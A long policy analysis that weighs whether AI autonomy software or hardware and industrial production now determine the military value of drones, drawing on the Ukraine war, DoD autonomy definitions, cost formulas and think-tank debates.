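# Software-led and hardware-led military modernisation: does AI software now drive the value of drones and autonomous systems?

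## What hardware and software do in a drone, and four meanings of value

Drones, or uncrewed systems, are vehicles that fly, drive or sail with nobody aboard. For decades armed forces bought them in small numbers, mostly as costly reconnaissance aircraft. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made them a mass weapon. Ukraine alone produced about 2 million in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By 2026 drones carried out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, Bondar and Matt Mande estimate in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

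This growth has set off a dispute about what a defence ministry should pay for. Many officials, companies and analysts hold that software, above all AI, now determines what a drone is worth, and that budgets still favour hardware. They speak of "software-defined" weapons, whose functions change mainly through software updates rather than physical redesign. Critics answer that a drone's worth still depends on factories, parts and physics, or on military organisation. People in this dispute often mean different things by "value", and examining the parts of one drone helps show where they differ.

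### The parts of an FPV drone

Most of the drones Ukraine builds are first-person view (FPV) drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and often flies the drone into its target, so many of them make only one trip. Bondar put their average price at $200 to $1,000 and their usual range at 5 to 15 kilometres, at an event recorded in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025).

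The body is a light frame with four arms, and an electric motor turns a propeller at the end of each. A battery powers the motors through small circuits that set their speeds. One radio receives the pilot's commands and another sends back the video. The flight controller, a circuit board in the middle, holds motion sensors and a modest processor. The payload, usually an explosive charge, hangs from the frame or sits on top. "Airframe" here means the whole physical drone (structure, motors, battery, radios, sensors and payload) without its mission software.

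Ukrainians sort these drones mainly by propeller diameter. Seven inches was the common size in 2022, but by 2025 some models had reached 13 inches because crews wanted heavier payloads, longer range and room for extra equipment. Adding a release mechanism turns the same basic quadcopter into a bomber, and adding a second radio turns it into a relay station. Some of the flexibility that people credit to software therefore comes from parts a soldier can swap.

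### The software layers

The lowest layer is flight control. No human could balance four motors by hand, so a program reads the motion sensors hundreds of times a second or more and corrects each motor to hold the angle the pilot has asked for. Every quadcopter needs this program, which involves no AI, and good versions are free. ZIR System, a Ukrainian maker of autonomy kits, builds on the open-source autopilot ArduPilot. In this trivial sense, a drone is worthless without software. The dispute is about the layers above flight control, which this report calls autonomy software. These programs let a drone navigate, recognise objects, track a target or coordinate with other drones with less human control.

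Navigation software works out where the drone is and how to reach the next point, usually using satellite positioning. Where that fails, optical navigation can estimate movement from how the ground shifts between camera images. Drones from the American manufacturer Skydio could at first do this only below 30 metres, because from higher up the cameras found too few visual features to track. CSIS reports that better algorithms and more flight data raised the limit to 300 metres. The gain came from software, but on a drone with six wide-angle navigation cameras, which a $500 FPV drone does not have.

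Automatic target recognition software detects an object that stands out in the sensor image, classifies it (as a truck or a person, say), and tracks it as it moves. The classifier is a neural network, a statistical model that developers train on labelled pictures. Ukrainian firms favour small networks and small datasets because the chip on a cheap drone can run little else. According to Bondar's study, the recognition range is about 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. Fog, darkness and decoys reduce this range, and developers have to keep supplying new battlefield images as the enemy changes its camouflage.

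Terminal guidance, which Ukrainians often call the "last mile", steers the drone over the final stretch to a target already chosen. The operator marks an object on the screen, and the program tracks that part of the image from frame to frame and keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the pilot's link drops. This is simpler than recognition because the program doesn't need to identify the object. ZIR's kit does both terminal guidance and recognition. According to the company, it locks on from 1 kilometre away, hits within about 90 centimetres, and can follow a vehicle moving at 64 kilometres an hour.

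Coordination software would let a few operators run many drones that divide up targets and keep out of one another's way. Popular accounts call this a "swarm". Bondar's study, whose evidence runs to about the end of 2024, found only small-scale experiments with it in Ukraine.

The last layer is software at headquarters rather than on the drone. It gathers reports from many sensors, shows them on a common map and helps officers assign drones to tasks. Ukraine's version, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now takes in drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and civilian reports. It also tracks whose drone is where, a difficult job in a force with around 400 types of drone. Software that also helps a headquarters find, rank and assign targets is called a targeting-support system; the American example is the Maven Smart System.

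Software and hardware are hard to count separately in drones. Onboard autonomy usually arrives at the front as a module about the size of a bar of soap, with a chip and sometimes a camera inside. Because a factory has to make the chip, the module could be counted as either software or hardware.

### Why jamming creates a demand for autonomy

An ordinary FPV drone depends on radio. Jamming blocks its radio signals, or those used for satellite navigation, with noise on the same frequencies. Spoofing sends the receiver false satellite signals so that it computes the wrong position.

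Geometry favours the jammer. In open air the strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, the jammer's signal reaches the drone stronger by a factor of

(distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

For a drone 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer beside the target, the factor is 20², or 400. Antennas, terrain and the quality of the radio change the figure a lot. But the factor rises with every metre the drone flies towards a defended target, so the link tends to fail just when the pilot needs it most. Flying low also weakens the link, because hills and trees come between the drone and the pilot's antenna.

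In 2022, Skydio's older X2 drone, which transmitted on fixed frequencies, lost contact under Russian jamming, and this damaged the firm's reputation with Ukrainian troops. Engineers can counter jamming with radios that change frequency, a thin cable from pilot to drone, or software that lets the drone finish the flight alone. Bondar told the CSIS audience that AI on these drones mainly serves to overcome jamming and spoofing, and that the cable was a "much simpler solution". By that account, the value of terminal guidance depends on the enemy's jamming and on how well the alternatives work.

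A shortage of people also creates demand for autonomy. CSIS estimates that a typical FPV strike takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander. Terminal guidance does not replace these people, but it makes the pilot's job easier to learn. Bondar's study gives training times of 30 minutes to a day for drones with autonomous functions.

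### From remote control to a weapon that selects its own targets

The standard American definitions come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. If an operator can step in and stop an attack, the system is still autonomous but "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches full autonomy to the more familiar phrase "human out of the loop", supervised autonomy to "human on the loop", and semi-autonomy to "human in the loop".

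The directive probably does not cover a plain FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact, since it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually. With terminal guidance, the drone becomes semi-autonomous, because a person still picks the target. The same drone, with the same chip, becomes an autonomous weapon if it is sent to attack any tank it finds in a given area. The Department of Defense accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as something an operator can select, but not a model of tank.

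That boundary can be unclear in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm sent against a tank formation that scout aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The article also distinguishes what a weapon can do from what its owners allow. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, yet operators have approved each attack. Israel's Harpy, which has sought out and destroyed radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably met the definition of an autonomous weapon long before modern AI. A high degree of autonomy is therefore poor evidence of advanced software.

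Most of what people call AI drones in Ukraine are semi-autonomous at most. The disputed case is the Russian V2U, a loitering munition (a one-way attack drone that can search or wait before it strikes). Just Security describes it as reportedly able to select and engage targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande also call it fully autonomous, but write in the same paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. The two statements are compatible if the second sets a higher bar, as it seems to. It requires a machine that takes a goal and plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike, and a weapon could pass the American test while falling well short of that.

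The American test may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Bondar and Mande want the new text to cover headquarters software as well. They argue that a program that chooses targets for a hundred drones is making the lethal decision wherever it runs.

### What one more copy costs

Every thousand FPV drones need four thousand motors. By contrast, programmers can produce a program almost instantly once they have written it, whereas every redesign of a physical product requires tooling and material, according to Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. Their paper, *Embrace New Ways to Buy Software or the Pentagon Will Fall Behind*, is about defence purchasing in general.

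Economists call the cost of one more unit its marginal cost, and a cost that stays the same however many units follow a fixed cost. If a program costs F to develop and c to install on each drone, its average cost over n drones is

F/n + c

Software is cheap per drone only for a buyer who puts it on a great many drones. Ignoring c, a hypothetical program that costs $10 million to write would add $10 to the cost of each drone if spread over a million drones, but $1,000, the price of an expensive FPV drone, if spread over 10,000. The figure of 10,000 is realistic, since Ukrainian forces began buying that many AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half of one percent of that year's production.

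Software's advantage is clearest in updates. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones across the country to listen for incoming drones and missiles. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its model, and then upgrades every station remotely.

With drones, however, every module needs a chip, so c is never zero. Fitting ZIR's kit to a new drone model takes several weeks to a month because engineers have to adjust each design by hand. Recognition models also become outdated and need new data, so part of the fixed cost becomes a recurring one.

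An enemy who recovers a crashed drone could copy its code as easily as the owner can, so Ukrainian developers encrypt it. If several firms offer equally good programs, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of making a copy, which is low. A supplier can charge much more only if it has something its rivals lack, such as better data or a contract that excludes them.

### Four meanings of "value"

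Consider a small taxi firm. Cars, fuel and wages take nearly all of its spending. A free map app lets each driver complete twelve trips a shift where nine used to be the limit, and the app's maker earns nothing from the firm. A booking platform keeps a fifth of every fare, at a handsome profit, because passengers look nowhere else. Then it snows, the winter tyres are late, and no car can leave the garage. Which of these is most valuable to the firm? The answer depends on the question:

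- **Combat value** is how much an input adds to military results. The map app does the equivalent for the taxi firm when it adds three trips a shift.
- **Cost share** is the part of total spending that goes to an input. Cars, fuel and wages dominate it.
- **Captured value** is the revenue and profit that the supplier of an input can keep. The booking platform does best here.
- **Scarce input** means the input whose shortage limits the whole force at a given time. For the taxi firm, this week, that is tyres.

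Airframes and software produce combat value only together, so it makes no sense to ask what fraction of that value belongs to software. If combat value is measured by the number of targets engaged, it equals the number of drones sent multiplied by the success rate, which is the share of drones that reach and engage their target. A thousand drones with a success rate of 20 percent engage 200 targets. Doubling either number raises the total to 400. A buyer can only ask what the next dollar spent on airframes or software would add, given everything else the force already has.

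For a guidance module the sum is short. If an airframe costs a, the module costs m, and the module raises the success rate from s to s′, then it lowers the cost of each engagement when

m/a < s′/s − 1

On a $500 airframe, a module that doubles the success rate pays for itself at any price below $500. One that raises the rate by a tenth must cost less than $50. The formula leaves out pilots' time and differences in the value of targets, and it assumes that the force can buy as many airframes as it wants. If it cannot, a module may be worth more than the formula implies, because it produces more successes from a limited supply of airframes.

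People who claim that value has moved to software are mostly talking about combat value. When Bondar and Mande write of the software that directs drones, "It is the warfighting system", they mean that the side with the better software wins more engagements. The complaint about budgets is a claim about cost share. It does not follow from the claim about combat value without further argument, because a program that is cheap to copy might improve results greatly while taking up very little of the budget. A small software budget could then be a bargain as easily as a mistake. Investors who expect software firms to earn the profits are making a claim about captured value, which can be entirely separate from usefulness, as the taxi firm's free map shows.

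The two sides disagree most directly about what is scarce. Bondar and Mande write that for the United States, buying drones is "the easy part" and the hard part is the software that would connect them. Those who stress production think the shortage is in airframes and their parts. Either side could be right about one country and wrong about another, and a new jammer or a blocked shipment of parts could change the answer within months.

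## The case that software now leads

Bondar and Mande's remark that buying drones is the easy part belongs to a line of argument that began in business about fifteen years ago. In August 2011 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm a16z, published *Why Software Is Eating the World*. He expected software companies to take over large parts of the economy, and he saw industries "from movies to agriculture to national defense" already running on software. Andreessen was writing about captured value, meaning which companies would win and what they were worth, but defence writers later turned his slogan into a claim about combat value.

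### How the idea reached defence ministries

Nand Mulchandani and Jack Shanahan did most to apply Andreessen's argument to the military. Mulchandani came from Silicon Valley to be the first chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Shanahan, a retired air force general, had directed the centre and, before that, Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. *Software-Defined Warfare* (Mulchandani and Shanahan, 2022) opened with Andreessen's essay and described the US military as an industrial-age organisation that still thought in tanks, ships and aircraft.

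Mulchandani and Shanahan took the term "software-defined" from data centres. A company that outgrew its mainframe, the giant computer of an earlier era, had to buy another. Then firms such as Sun Microsystems sold small servers that a customer could add one at a time, and central software came to run thousands of them as a single machine. Repairing a broken server was not urgent, because an identical one could take over. In this comparison the aircraft carrier is the mainframe. It costs upward of $10 billion, and a few $10 million missiles might put it out of action, leaving the ships around it with little to do. Mulchandani and Shanahan wanted large numbers of cheap, disposable "endpoints" instead, meaning the drones, vehicles and weapons at the far end of the network.

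Soare, Singh and Nouwens (2023) traced software's growing role back to 1960 in *Software-defined Defence*, a report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. They reported that software performed 8 percent of the F-4 fighter's functions in 1960, 45 percent of the F-16's in 1982 and 80 percent of the F-22's in 2000. The German armed forces' Cyber Innovation Hub (2025) went further, writing that software now defines 80 percent of what modern weapon systems contribute to military capability.

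The fighter figures, including the 80 percent, count functions and show how far designers have moved work from mechanical parts and pilots into code. They do not measure software's share of combat value. An F-22 cannot fly without software, but it cannot fly without engines either, and nobody credits the engines with a fixed percentage of its combat value. The figures also do not show how to spend additional money, and they are not shares of cost. Soare and colleagues note that software is still the smallest part of a programme's total cost.

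The idea soon became close to official in Washington. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, the same outlook appears in the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors and weapons through one network, and in Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems in under two years. In March 2025 a commission of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, called for a "software-centric, hardware-enabled" way of fighting. Its report, *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025), drew on more than seventy interviews and consultations to make nine recommendations, mostly about data, testing, purchasing rules and staff. A year later, at an acquisition symposium of the US Naval Postgraduate School, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert (2026) used bolder wording in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, describing a form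 of war in which "code—not platforms—becomes the decisive differentiator".

### The argument in five steps

None of these authors numbers the steps, but the case comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Airframes are becoming cheap and similar. Mulchandani and Shanahan call hardware "low-margin, commodity products" and want the Pentagon to profit from falling prices as data centres did. Low margins are a matter of captured value: if many factories can make an airframe, none of them can charge much for it. The two authors also make a claim about the scarce input. They write that crews, rather than aircraft, limit how many drones the United States can fly. One Predator or Reaper, the large drones of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, can need about 100 people once mechanics and intelligence analysts are counted in. Buying more airframes then makes the staffing problem worse, unless software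 reduces the number of people behind each one.

2. Software can change a fielded fleet overnight. This premise concerns combat value, and especially how long it lasts once the enemy has adapted. Soare and colleagues put major mid-life upgrades 12 to 16 years apart, whereas new software can add functions in weeks or months. Slides that the German defence ministry presented to industry through AFCEA (2024), a military communications association, give innovation cycles of about ten years, about two years, and weeks, presumably for platforms, their computers and their applications. Schmidt and colleagues' best example is Aegis, the combat system on American warships, which the Navy updated at sea in 2024. They also describe a drone that switches from reconnaissance to electronic attack when its crew loads different software. That works only if the drone already carries a transmitter capable of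 jamming. An update can use only the parts that the factory put in.

3. One program serves many platforms. Mulchandani and Shanahan imagine a "TankOS", a "FighterOS" and a "ShipOS", modelled on the family of operating systems that Apple runs on its phones, tablets and computers. For the buyer this is about cost share, since a fixed development cost spread over more machines adds less to each. For the supplier it is about captured value, because a firm whose program runs on everything is hard to replace.

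4. Data from combat improves the software. AI software is "never done", in Mulchandani and Shanahan's phrase: recordings from the field go back to developers, who retrain the model and send it out again. The gain is in combat value. It may also be in captured value, since a supplier with better combat data has something its rivals cannot copy. Raw data is plentiful. McNamara and colleagues estimate that the US military would generate about 352 terabytes a day in 2025, a figure they reach by doubling a 2017 count of 22 terabytes every two years. Usable data is another matter. According to Soare and colleagues, 99 percent of the video from Predators and Reapers went to waste before Project Maven.

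5. So advantage goes to whoever updates fastest. Mulchandani and Shanahan expect the side that adapts faster to gain "a significant competitive advantage", and they count the updating of AI models in the field as part of adapting. This is again combat value, now measured against an opponent who is updating too.

### How well the premises support the conclusion

Cheap airframes help this argument less than its proponents think because, other things being equal, cheaper hardware makes software a worse purchase. By the formula in the previous section, a guidance module that doubles the success rate is worth at most the price of the airframe, since the buyer could get the same number of successful engagements by sending a second drone. If the price of an airframe falls from $500 to $250, the most the module can be worth also falls to $250.

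Crews change the sum. Let h be the cost of the crew's time for each drone sent, and suppose the module leaves it unchanged. In the same notation as before, the module then lowers the cost of an engagement when

m < (a + h)(s′/s − 1)

If an airframe cost $250 and crew time cost $750, a module that doubled the success rate would be worth up to $1,000. It would still be worth up to $750 if airframes were nearly free. The economic case for software therefore depends on people being expensive or scarce, and Mulchandani and Shanahan's figure of a hundred people per Reaper supports it better than their remarks about commodity hardware.

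Their comparison with data centres is good evidence that many cheap, interchangeable machines can beat a few expensive ones at some tasks, but weak evidence for steering those machines from a centre, since enemy jamming would disrupt central control first. They argue that internet companies already connect billions of users and machines, so software could surely manage a battlefield. But a company that runs a data centre controls the network inside it, and nobody is jamming the cables. They partly acknowledge this difference, accepting that technology firms do not usually have to worry about bombs and that a drone must be able to carry on alone if its link breaks.

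The premises about shared programs and combat data are also in some tension. Mulchandani and Shanahan themselves observe that images from the snowy or muddy fields of Eastern Europe look nothing like the open water of the South China Sea, and that AI works best when developers retrain it on data from the place where it will operate. A lead that one army builds in Ukraine may therefore be worth much less in the Pacific. The flight software could be the same in both places, but developers might have to retrain the recognition model, the part that combat data improves most, from scratch.

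### What a military must own before it can update quickly

Overnight updates are still unusual. Soare and colleagues report that in 2021–22 more than half of the Pentagon's major unclassified programmes used methods designed for frequent releases. Fewer than a third of those delivered new functions more often than every six months, and fewer than a tenth did so every two to four weeks. The main technical obstacle is that most advanced military software is embedded, meaning it was written for one particular machine, which engineers have to modify to add a function. A single company designed, developed and manufactured the mission computers of the Harrier, Hornet and Growler jets, and it produced three software releases in ten years.

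These authors all recommend decoupling as the remedy, which means separating software from hardware so that either can change without the other. *Software Defined Defence (SDD)*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes the aim as adding features without a major overhaul of the hardware each time. To see what this takes, suppose a defence ministry owns three makes of drone and wants to put the same new tracking program on all of them.

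To work on different drones, a tracking program first needs an interface, a published list of commands and replies that programmers call an API (application programming interface). The list might include "fly to this point", "turn the camera left" and "report the remaining battery". Each airframe maker writes the code that turns the commands into motor speeds, and the tracking program's developer never has to see that code. If three drones follow the same list, one program can fly all three.

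Military systems often cannot share data with one another. The F-22 and F-35 have incompatible data links, and the US Air Force eventually dropped the F-22 from a programme meant to connect its aircraft with command centres. At a NATO demonstration in 2019, a German armoured brigade's systems could not exchange data, so soldiers sent reconnaissance reports on their own unsecured mobile phones.

Who owns the interface matters as much as whether one exists. A supplier that controls the list of commands can charge rivals for using it, or change it whenever a competitor catches up. Mulchandani and Shanahan therefore want the Pentagon to own the interfaces and leave the applications to companies, with any firm allowed to build on the interfaces without paying a fee. Some governments go further and keep the rights to the software itself. Linus Terhorst, in *Swarming Software’s Defence Industrial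 Implications*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, doubts that governments should do this, because they often lack the engineers to keep developing complex code. He would have them set modular standards and make suppliers compete again at intervals.

The ministry also needs data to retrain the tracking program. It must get the video off the drones, have the legal right to use it, and store it in a form that another company's tools can read. Mulchandani and Shanahan complain that the American military's version of syncing a phone is to pull a hard drive out of an aircraft and ship it across the country. They use "Roach Motel", the name of an American cockroach trap, for a supplier's system that takes data in and never lets it out.

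Finally, the ministry needs a way to test each new version and send it to the drones. Testing has to cover all three airframes, under jamming and alongside the other systems they work with, and show that a fix has not broken something else. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert warn that testing is not keeping up with the new software reaching the field. Schmidt and Guertin have each served as the Pentagon's director of operational testing. Project Overmatch, a Navy effort to network its forces, fielded one capability quickly through over-the-air updates, but checking that it worked with other systems at scale was slow and complicated. The F-35's combat simulator had to be abandoned and restarted, and it became usable only after more than 1,000 of the aircraft had been built.

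A slow step like this limits the time saved by speeding up other steps. Suppose an update takes two weeks to write, ten to test and two to install. If an AI coding tool cuts the writing to a day, the update still takes more than twelve weeks. Schmidt and colleagues similarly argue that such tools speed up development and so give testers more to check. They add that the Pentagon has sharply cut the office responsible for independent testing.

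Separating software from hardware also has drawbacks. Terhorst concedes that a closed system, where one firm designs the airframe and software together, can perform better within its own family of products. Schmidt and colleagues warn that a single bad update to shared software could cause failures across many connected systems, a risk that a fleet of incompatible machines largely avoids.

### A strong claim and a weak one

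"Software now leads" can mean two things. The strong claim is that software matters more than hardware. The weak claim is that, for a given stock of hardware, software is now the cheapest way to get better results. Schmidt and colleagues' phrase about code and platforms and the Cyber Innovation Hub's 80 percent figure are examples of the strong claim. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum also made it when, as head of Germany's cyber and information forces, he told AFCEA that "ships, aircraft and tanks are just hardware around processors".

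McNamara and colleagues lean towards the weak claim. The first benefit they list, which they call the most urgent, is upgrading the United States' ageing platforms. *The Future of Digital Deterrence in Central and Eastern Europe*, from the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC, likewise holds that software "maximises the value of hardware", and that the marginal return is larger for small forces. Soare and colleagues decline to rank software and hardware. Mulchandani and Shanahan are harder to place. In 2022 they published a CSIS paper and an op-ed, both titled *Software-defined warfare*. The paper calls software the most potent weapon available, but the op-ed says hardware "is as important as ever".

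Several of the people making these claims have something to sell. Andreessen's firm now runs a fund of about $1.8 billion whose focus includes defence, according to Semafor's *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind*. Scale AI, Skydio and Helsing, a German maker of military AI, were among the sponsors of the Atlantic Council commission, and executives from all three served as industry commissioners. The commission recommended that the Pentagon buy commercial software by default and justify any custom development, which would benefit these companies. But Lockheed Martin and Saab were also sponsors, and companies that build aircraft have their own reasons to favour upgrading old ones. The German defence ministry (BMVg) wrote its position paper, *Software Defined Defence*, jointly with three industry associations. By contrast, CSIS states that no direct sponsor paid for Mulchandani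 and Shanahan's paper, and Schmidt and colleagues write as academics and former officials. Although former heads of testing might be expected to ask for more testing, the strongest wording in the debate comes from people without an obvious product to sell.

Analysts can test the weak claim one system at a time by comparing the price of a program with the extra engagements it produces. Later sections do this for AI guidance in Ukraine. The claim could be true of one drone but not another, and even where it is true, the software is of little use to a force that has run out of airframes.

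The strong claim is harder to test, because neither software nor hardware produces anything alone. The most sensible reading of "decisive differentiator" is that when two armies have similar airframes, the one with better software wins. That is plausible, but it is just as plausible that more or better airframes decide the outcome when the software is similar. The answer depends on which input opponents will find easier to match. Proponents of software expect it to be the airframe, because they see hardware becoming a commodity. Yet good flight software is already free and code costs almost nothing to copy, whereas a factory that makes a million motors takes time and money to build.

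## The case that hardware and production still lead

The opposing case begins with factories, which are slow and expensive to set up. Martin Feldmann, a manufacturing entrepreneur, and Gene Keselman, a lecturer at MIT, argued in *Factories First* (2025) that a country wins or loses a drone war largely by what its industry can build before the fighting starts. They asked Congress to commit $25–30 billion over five years to small drones, so that manufacturers would know they had a buyer.

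Other critics of the software argument defend aircraft carriers, submarines and bombers. They argue that expensive platforms matter more than cheap drones, which is a claim about which weapons to build. People often confuse this with the claim that production matters more than software, which is about output, whatever the factories make. Feldmann and Keselman put production first but reject the claim about platforms, since they want quadcopters by the hundred million.

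Software's advocates also merge two separate claims. A contributor to War on the Rocks predicted in the same passage that weapons with fast software updates would win and that cheap fleets would matter more than "a handful of exquisite, costly assets". The first prediction could be right even if the second is wrong, because expensive assets such as aircraft carriers also run on software.

The case for hardware has four premises: software can only make an existing force more effective; range, payload, speed and stealth are physical properties; weapons production and stockpiles decide long wars; and good software spreads more quickly than factories.

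### A multiplier needs something to multiply

Better guidance is useful only to a force that has drones, and its benefit is limited because the success rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Perfect guidance would multiply results by five if 20 percent of drones currently succeed, but would add only a quarter if 80 percent do. Any further increase would have to come from more airframes, so the case for expanding production grows stronger as software improves.

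Most forces are far from the ceiling, though. In RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, airpower specialist Justin Bronk writes that only a small fraction of the drones Ukraine launches usually reach their targets. At such low rates, better software can still replace many extra airframes and the crews to fly them.

Software also needs physical networks. Quitugua (2025), in *Friction, Fog, and Failure in a Software-Defined Force*, warned that a force that relies on shared networks will fail at the moments that matter most unless those networks can survive attack. Ukraine's drone operations depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. The price of a $500 drone excludes the cost of those satellites, which others paid for. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Starlink took a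 decade to build, and Ukraine also needs a spread of workshops and laboratories to keep adapting its drones.

### Range, payload and the Pacific

Better software can plan a shorter route or waste less of the battery, but it can't add energy to the battery or make the motors lift a heavier explosive charge. Erik Davis, a US Army colonel who is otherwise a strong advocate of cheap drones, concedes in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025) that few drones could lift even one 155 mm artillery shell, and that none can match the speed and range of a hypersonic missile.

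Distance makes these limits more serious. For *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and found that geography put the United States at a significant disadvantage. American drones would need long range and endurance, which typically cost more, according to CNAS. An article in *Foreign Affairs* adds that cheap drones cannot get through the air defences the United States would face in such a war.

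Jonathan Panter, a political scientist and former US Navy surface warfare officer, makes this argument in *A Skeptic's View of the Hype Machine and Business Model* (2025) as part of a broader criticism of "cheap mass", the idea of winning with large numbers of inexpensive weapons. He thinks its promoters generalise too much from Ukraine, which used its drones alongside expensive Western air defences, missiles and intelligence. In his view, Ukraine's explosive sea drones gave it a strategic advantage only because crews could launch them from the shore over short distances, against a Russian navy that fought badly and could not control damage to its ships.

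Panter argues that in the Pacific, large crewed ships would have to carry such boats to the battle, and that no underwater drone could match a nuclear submarine's range and firepower. American strikes on Iran needed stealth bombers. Panter also suspects that many firms selling cheap drones hope to make their money from software licences.

The Hoover essay draws a parallel with the late nineteenth century, when France hoped that swarms of small, cheap torpedo boats would make British battleships obsolete. Britain responded with the torpedo boat destroyer, a larger and more complex ship that outclassed them. Torpedoes eventually helped end the battleship's dominance, but only once aircraft could carry them, and those aircraft flew from expensive carriers. The essay concludes that a navy fighting far from home will always need some large ship to bring its small weapons within range.

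Bronk makes a related case for Europe. A guided bomb costs around $20,000–30,000, can destroy armoured vehicles and command posts, and is easy for existing factories to make in quantity. That price excludes the jet and the campaign against enemy air defences that has to come first, just as the price of an FPV drone excludes Starlink. Bronk would use cheap drones mainly as decoys and jammers to exhaust the defences before the aircraft arrive. He extended the argument to a war with China in *America's Drone Delusion* (2025).

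Advocates of cheap drones have good answers to some of these objections. In May 2025, Magura sea drones carrying converted air-to-air missiles shot down two Su-30 fighters. The Modern War Institute's *Beyond FPVs* describes this as the first reported case of its kind. Bad seamanship may explain why Ukrainian sea drones sank Russian warships, but it does not explain the loss of these aircraft.

A month later, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, in an operation called Spiderweb. In an article on CIMSEC's *Drones/Unmanned* page, Joseph Hanacek and Josh Richards wrote that each drone cost a few hundred dollars and that Russia lost more than a third of its nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine had smuggled the drones into Russia on trucks, which did the job Panter wants a warship to do, so the drones flew only the last few kilometres.

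In *We Can’t Buy Our Way Out* (2025), T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, proposes hiding missiles and long-range drones in standard shipping containers, which merchant ships could carry across the Pacific. He also argues that cheap drones need not be short-ranged. Ukraine's FP-1 flies 1,600 kilometres with a payload of up to 120 kilograms, and in 2025 its makers were producing 100 a day. China's Sunflower drone has a range of 2,000 kilometres.

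Range also matters less to a defender. Taiwan could use FPV drones against troops landing on its beaches, according to the CNAS researchers in The Economist's *Why a drone war in Asia would look different*. A drone does not need long range when its target is sailing towards it from 20 kilometres away, according to an Australian commentary, The Strategist's *Ukraine’s drone attack offers fearful lessons for a Chinese invasion force*. Panter's argument about distance is therefore much stronger for the United States than for Taiwan.

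These answers support the case for cheap weapons more than the case for software. An FP-1 reaches distant targets because it has wings, an engine and enough fuel, and a container ship is also a physical platform.

Hammes also uses the production argument against the weapons Panter prefers. Hammes argues that American industry could not build enough of today's ships and aircraft for a long war, even with unlimited money. A few hits could also put many of them out of action. Hammes cites a naval study of cruise missile attacks between 1967 and 1994, which found that it took an average of 1.2 hits to disable a ship. But well-defended ships are hard to hit. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, targeted American warships more than 170 times between October 2023 and March 2025 without hitting one, although they sank two merchant ships. The defence cost the United States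 over $1 billion.

In *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, Keating proposes that a navy combine large numbers of affordable long-range drones with a smaller stock of precision missiles.

### Whether armed drones are revolutionary

Layton Mandle, a researcher at the US Army War College, doubted that armed drones had changed war very much. In *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (2025), published in the college's online journal, War Room, Mandle argued that small drones had brought local tactical gains without affecting the outcome of the war, that countermeasures were catching up, and that drones had not made up for the shortage of soldiers. FPV drones reportedly destroyed only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles, and most of their strikes came after mines or anti-tank missiles had stopped the target.

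Mandle published in May 2025, and later figures point the other way. Davis cites reports that FPV drones account for half of Russia's T-90 tank losses. In September 2026 Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). By late October Ukraine had counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones since the start of the year (ArmyInform, *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*, 2026).

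The last two figures come from officials of a country at war, and the numbers all measure different things: vehicles, one model of tank, strikes, and people. If a mine stops a tank and a drone then burns it, the loss could be attributed to either weapon. Even if the true figures are much lower, drones now look far more important than in Mandle's account.

Bronk does not want NATO to rely on drones, but agrees that they have become the main source of Russian losses. On this view, part of the drones' combat value comes from the older weapons that make those losses possible. Minefields hold Russian forces up, while artillery, missiles and glide bombs force them to disperse. Bronk expects that Russian troops would find drones much easier to deal with if NATO bought them instead of these weapons.

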